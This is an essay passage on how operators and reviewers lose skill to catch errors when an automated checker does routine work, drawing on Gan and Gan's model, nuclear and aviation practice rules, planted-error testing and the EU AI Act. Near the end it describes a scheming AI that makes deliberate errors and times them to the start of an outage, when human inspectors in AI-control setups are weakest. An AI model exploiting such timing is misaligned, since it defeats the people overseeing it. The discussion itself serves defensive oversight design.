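All these figures come from a model with invented inputs, and nobody has measured them in a real organization. In the model, people lose 15% of their skill per period, but Gan and Gan do not specify how long a period is. The checker is unavailable 20% of the time, and an outage lasts about eight periods on average. New training takes effect after one period, which helps explain the quick recovery.

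The model also leaves out automation bias. Its simulated reviewers make full use of the checker's evidence and never defer to the checker when it is wrong. Many people followed the wrong diagnosis in the life-support experiment, so the model's 99.3% error detection rate with a good checker may be optimistic.

Everyone in the model also knows when the checker has stopped, so the model describes an automation failure. If the checker instead keeps running but misses a new kind of error, reviewers will not know they need to rely on their own skill, and the calculation applies only once somebody has recognised the problem.

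The central result depends on a better checker reducing the benefit of extra skill. In the model, a better checker instead increases that benefit when the organization tolerates very few false alarms (less than about 2.3%) and its reviewers detect fewer than half of the errors. Reviewers then need such strong evidence before objecting that one weak source is rarely enough, but two together may be.

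For example, suppose a reviewer has only the basic evidence, and a weak checker would add 1 to d′². At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first unit of skill raises detection by about 8 percentage points without the checker and 9 with it. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it raises detection by about 17 points without the checker and 14 with it.

This exception is fairly narrow. Even with a strict limit on false alarms, a better checker leads the organization to keep less skill if the checker and the basic evidence together already detect at least half of the errors. But some tools make expertise more valuable in ways the formula does not cover. For example, a display that reveals unusual flow patterns in a distillation column might be useful only to an operator who can interpret them.

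The model gives a plausible reason for skill to decline, but the evidence from cockpits and clinics does not establish that organizations behave as it describes. Gan and Gan propose a trial in which researchers would give teams a checking tool in random order and repeatedly test them without it. A second randomized comparison would show whether extra training prevents a decline.

### Calculating the reserve

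An organization may decide that its staff must always be able to catch a certain share of errors, however rare outages are. Suppose they must detect 90% of errors without the checker, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The d′ they need is:

d′ = z(95%) + z(90%) = 1.645 + 1.282 ≈ 2.926

Squaring this gives about 8.56, and subtracting the basic evidence of 0.25 leaves a required skill of 8.31. The organization with the intermediate checker has a skill of 2.46, less than a third of the required level.

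Having exactly 8.31 when the outage starts would not be enough, because skill fades while the organization waits for new training to take effect. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill per period, and training that begins with the outage first helps four periods later. The existing skill then has to cover the decision at the start of the outage and the next three. If it starts at 1 times the requirement, it falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 times. To still meet the requirement at the fourth decision, it must start at:

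1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37 times the requirement

For the 90% target, that is a skill of about 11.4. Staff with this much skill would detect about 96% of errors at the start of the outage and 90% at the fourth decision. Staff who started with 8.31 would detect about 81% by then.

The multiple is sensitive to both assumptions. If training took eight periods to help, the starting skill would have to be about 2.09 times the requirement. If training took four periods but people lost 15% of their skill per period, the starting skill would have to be about 1.63 times the requirement.

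An organization needs a smaller reserve if people are already in training when the outage begins. If trainees who finish one period into the outage add 0.2 times the required skill, the organization can start with 1.15 times the requirement instead of 1.37. These figures are based on the assumption that checking by hand during the outage does not keep people in practice. If it does, the organization needs less.

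Accepting more false alarms lowers the skill required. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, detecting 90% of errors takes a d′ of about 2.12, so the required skill falls from 8.31 to 4.26. Multiplying by 1.37 gives a starting skill of about 5.84. Staff with that skill would detect only about 79% of errors at the usual 5% false-alarm rate, but they could meet the 90% target throughout the wait if the organization accepted the 20% rate during outages.

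During an outage, when staff are already doing the checker's job, the organization would also need enough people to investigate about four times as many false alarms.

The pattern of outages matters as well as their total length. A checker that is unavailable one working day a week and another that is unavailable for ten weeks in a row each year are both out of service roughly a fifth of the time. If training takes a month, people must already have the skill to cover a one-day outage, although they will hardly lose any in a day. In a ten-week outage, newly trained people can help during the last six weeks, but existing staff have to cover the first four.

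Keeping skill in reserve costs money, though perhaps not much. In Gan and Gan's illustration, guaranteeing that staff can always detect at least 50% of errors adds nothing to the costs of the two organizations with weaker checkers, because those organizations already keep that much skill. It adds about 15% to the costs of the organization with the best checker, which still has the lowest costs of the three.

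Some organizations need little or no skill in reserve because they have other protections, such as being able to postpone decisions, suspend the service or use a second, independent checker. At Yokkaichi, operators can return the column to conventional control, so they do not have to match the AI's judgement for weeks, but they still have to notice when to switch.

A reserve of skill also doesn't guarantee a quick response. Johnsen and Park (2025) report in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* that people can need ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. If an error could cause serious damage within five minutes, the plant needs an automatic safeguard, however skilled its operators are.

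### Rules that require recent practice

Some regulators already set a minimum amount of practice. A licensed operator at a US nuclear power plant must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter, according to the eCFR's *Conditions of licenses*, which was current in July 2026. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work under another operator's direction before returning to normal duty. These hours must include a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts, so they also help the operator catch up on the plant's current condition. (The NRC (2026) proposed a major revision of its reactor licensing rules that month, but its announcement mentioned no changes to operators' licences.)

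Under the eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*, an operator is active if they hold a required position on the shift crew and carry out its duties. The minimum is only 56 or 60 hours per quarter, and it is unclear how much practice operators get in that time, because on a quiet shift in a highly automated plant their duties may be mostly watching.

The rules on regular retraining do more to maintain the ability to catch errors. Every operator takes an operating test each year and must practise a long list of tasks and faults. Operators practise some every year, such as starting up the reactor and controlling the water supply to the steam generators by hand. They practise others every two years, such as a malfunction of an automatic system that controls the nuclear reaction, a failure of the instruments that measure it, and a control rod in the wrong position. They can use a simulator for any they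 don't perform at the plant.

Practising with a malfunctioning control system comes close to practising with automation errors. But the NRC requires operators to do this only once every two years, and it can approve a different programme based on an analysis of the job. The rule doesn't specify whether operators must discover the malfunction themselves or can be alerted by an alarm. If an alarm alerts them, the exercise tests how they respond but not whether they would have noticed the malfunction on their own.

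The NRC's newer rules for advanced reactors set no minimum number of shifts. Under the eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, each plant designs its own way to keep operators proficient, subject to the NRC's approval, and examines them at least every 24 months. For plants designed to limit an accident without relying on operators, the eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* also lets the plant propose how often to examine operators.

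This flexibility would let a plant replace quiet shifts with exercises in finding errors, which might preserve more of the relevant skill. It would also let a plant do little more than keep operators familiar with their displays. These operators will probably perform few manual actions, so they will depend more on designed practice than today's operators do.

US airline pilots must meet a different minimum. The eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires a pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days, either in flight or in an approved simulator. A pilot who falls short must make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The check pilot must then certify that the pilot is proficient, and may require more manoeuvres first.

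Meeting this minimum for takeoffs and landings does not ensure good manual flying. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues tested long-haul captains who had been landing more than three times as often as required, and about a quarter of them flew outside the limits allowed in a licence test. The rule also does not require pilots to practise noticing a wrong route or an autopilot in the wrong mode.

### Advice that nobody measured

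The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied partly on advice to get pilots to fly by hand more often. In January 2013, after an analysis of flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate. The business aviation association NBAA (2013) reported that this included periods of low workload. The FAA warned that constant use of automation could reduce a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly from a dangerous state.

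The FAA repeated its advice on manual flying in May 2017 in a second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*. The alert contains recommendations rather than requirements, and notes that other measures may work as well. Werfelman (2017), in *Maintaining Manual Skills*, explains that the FAA wanted crews to weigh the risks when deciding whether to fly manually.

Between the two alerts, the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General audited how the FAA oversaw pilots' use of automation. According to its report, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), the FAA estimated that automation was in use for 90% of flight time but had no way to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Three years after the first alert, the FAA had not checked whether manual flying had increased.

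The auditors also looked at monitoring, which includes watching the flight path and the automation's modes and cross-checking the other pilot. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned it. Eight of the nine airlines they visited covered it in courses on cockpit teamwork and decision-making, but the auditors thought these courses did not fully address it. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess monitoring except by listening to what pilots called out.

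A training rule that airlines did not have to follow until 2019 required them to include monitoring in simulator sessions, but not to evaluate how well pilots did it. The auditors reported that experts were concerned that pilots concentrate on the skills they will be evaluated on. The audit is now ten years old and may not describe current training, but it shows that a regulator can recommend practice without finding out whether pilots get it.

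More manual flying may also fail to exercise the skills that matter most for catching errors. In a simulator study by Casner and colleagues, pilots did poorly at navigating without the computer and cross-checking instruments, and flying a familiar approach by hand in good weather would give them little practice at either. The FAA's safety material cites the study as showing that skills such as navigation and recognising failures erode quickly without practice, but this overstates the result. The pilots nearly always noticed the instrument faults, and the researchers tested them only once, so they could not measure how quickly any skill had faded.

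Minimum hours, shifts and landings are still useful because a regulator can verify them easily and they keep people who have been away for months from returning without help. But these minimums do not measure how many errors people would catch. Gan and Gan suggest keeping the structure of the reactor rules, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests and supervised returns, but basing the minimum on how much practice people need to meet a detection target. To set the minimum this way, an organization has to measure how many errors people catch.

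### Testing people with planted errors

Real errors are often too rare to measure how well people detect them, so an organization can plant known errors among cases that experts have verified and test people with and without the automated checker. For example, an instructor could replay recorded shifts from a distillation column on a simulator and add a drifting sensor to some of them. The instructor would not tell the operators which recordings contained an error, and would count both the errors they caught and the false alarms they raised on unaltered recordings.

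Experts suggested to the DOT auditors that pilots be assessed on whether they detect changes to the autopilot's settings or deviations from the flight path, which goes further than listening for callouts. An instructor in a simulator could change a setting without warning and record whether the crew noticed, how long they took and what they did next.

Testing reviewers alone, the checker alone and the two together can also reveal automation bias. In Gan and Gan's example, the reviewers alone have a d′² of 2.71 and the checker alone has 6.25. If the reviewers use the checker well and the two sources of evidence are independent, the combined d′² should be 8.96, the sum of the two. A combined result of only 7 would show that some evidence was being wasted, either because reviewers were deferring to the checker or because both tended to miss the same errors. Repeating the checker's own test on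 recent work would also show whether it had become less accurate.

These tests need many cases. With 100 errors and 100 sound cases, a reviewer's estimated d′ has a standard error of about 0.25. If the reviewer's true d′ is 1.65, most results would fall between about 1.2 and 2.1. That is precise enough to show that the reviewer is well below the 2.93 needed for the 90% target. But in the model, losing 15% of their skill would lower their d′ only from about 1.65 to 1.53, a drop that would be easy to miss with a single test. Increasing the sound cases to 400 would reduce the standard error to about 0.16. An organization could also combine results from several people or wait longer between tests.

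A doctor might judge 200 short video clips in a day, but a reactor crew that takes half an hour per scenario would need 100 hours to complete 200 scenarios. Simulator tests can therefore identify serious weaknesses in reactor crews but are unlikely to measure gradual decline in a single crew.

People may also behave differently in a test because they expect errors. They tend to object more readily when errors are common, so a high hit rate in a test is weak evidence of a high hit rate at work. Comparing d′ instead corrects for this change in criterion, but not for people being more attentive when they know someone is testing them.

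Planting errors in ordinary work without telling people when would measure their attention as well as their skill. However, the organization would have to remove every planted error before it caused harm. It could plant only a few, because more would waste people's time and change how common errors are. One planted error per week gives 52 per year. If a reviewer caught half of them, the estimate of their hit rate would still be uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

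Planted errors also test operators only on the types of error that somebody thought to plant. If the planted error is always a drifting level sensor, operators will get better at finding drifting level sensors, and their scores may improve more than their ability to notice anything else. Casner and colleagues suspected a similar problem in airlines' training. Instructors can vary the errors and include some from real incidents, but they can't test for a problem that nobody has imagined.

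An AI system that made errors deliberately would be even harder to guard against. Gan and Gan discuss AI control, the study of how to use an AI safely even if it tries to cause harm. In some control methods, a less capable but trusted AI selects suspicious outputs for people to inspect, and researchers assume that an inspection always reveals an attack. If the inspectors lose skill, the method becomes less safe, even if the software and the number of inspections stay the same.

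Such an AI could also choose when to act. In the model, the organization with the best checker is most vulnerable at the start of an outage that follows a long period of normal running. A reserve that meets the target at all times would protect against this timing, but not against unfamiliar kinds of error or more outputs than people can inspect. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that it is crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without becoming too tired or making too many mistakes. A test of detection should therefore use a realistic workload as well as realistic errors.

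### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

According to Gan and Gan, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

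These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Together, the two articles cover several parts of a meaningful operator role, including the authority that the operators at Yokkaichi were unsure they had. Awareness of automation bias is less likely to help by itself, since warnings have not prevented the bias. Johnsen and Park also point out that human oversight depends on staffing, work processes and system design, as well as the overseer's knowledge.

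Gan and Gan note that the Act does not specify how overseers should maintain their competence once an AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they could manage if an automated component became unavailable. Suppose a company trains an operator thoroughly and then has an AI control the process for five years. The operator may still have the certificate and the authority to intervene, but no longer be able to recognise a wrong setting. The company could check this by testing the operator every year, without the AI's help, on recorded shifts with planted errors, and require supervised practice if they fell below a set standard.
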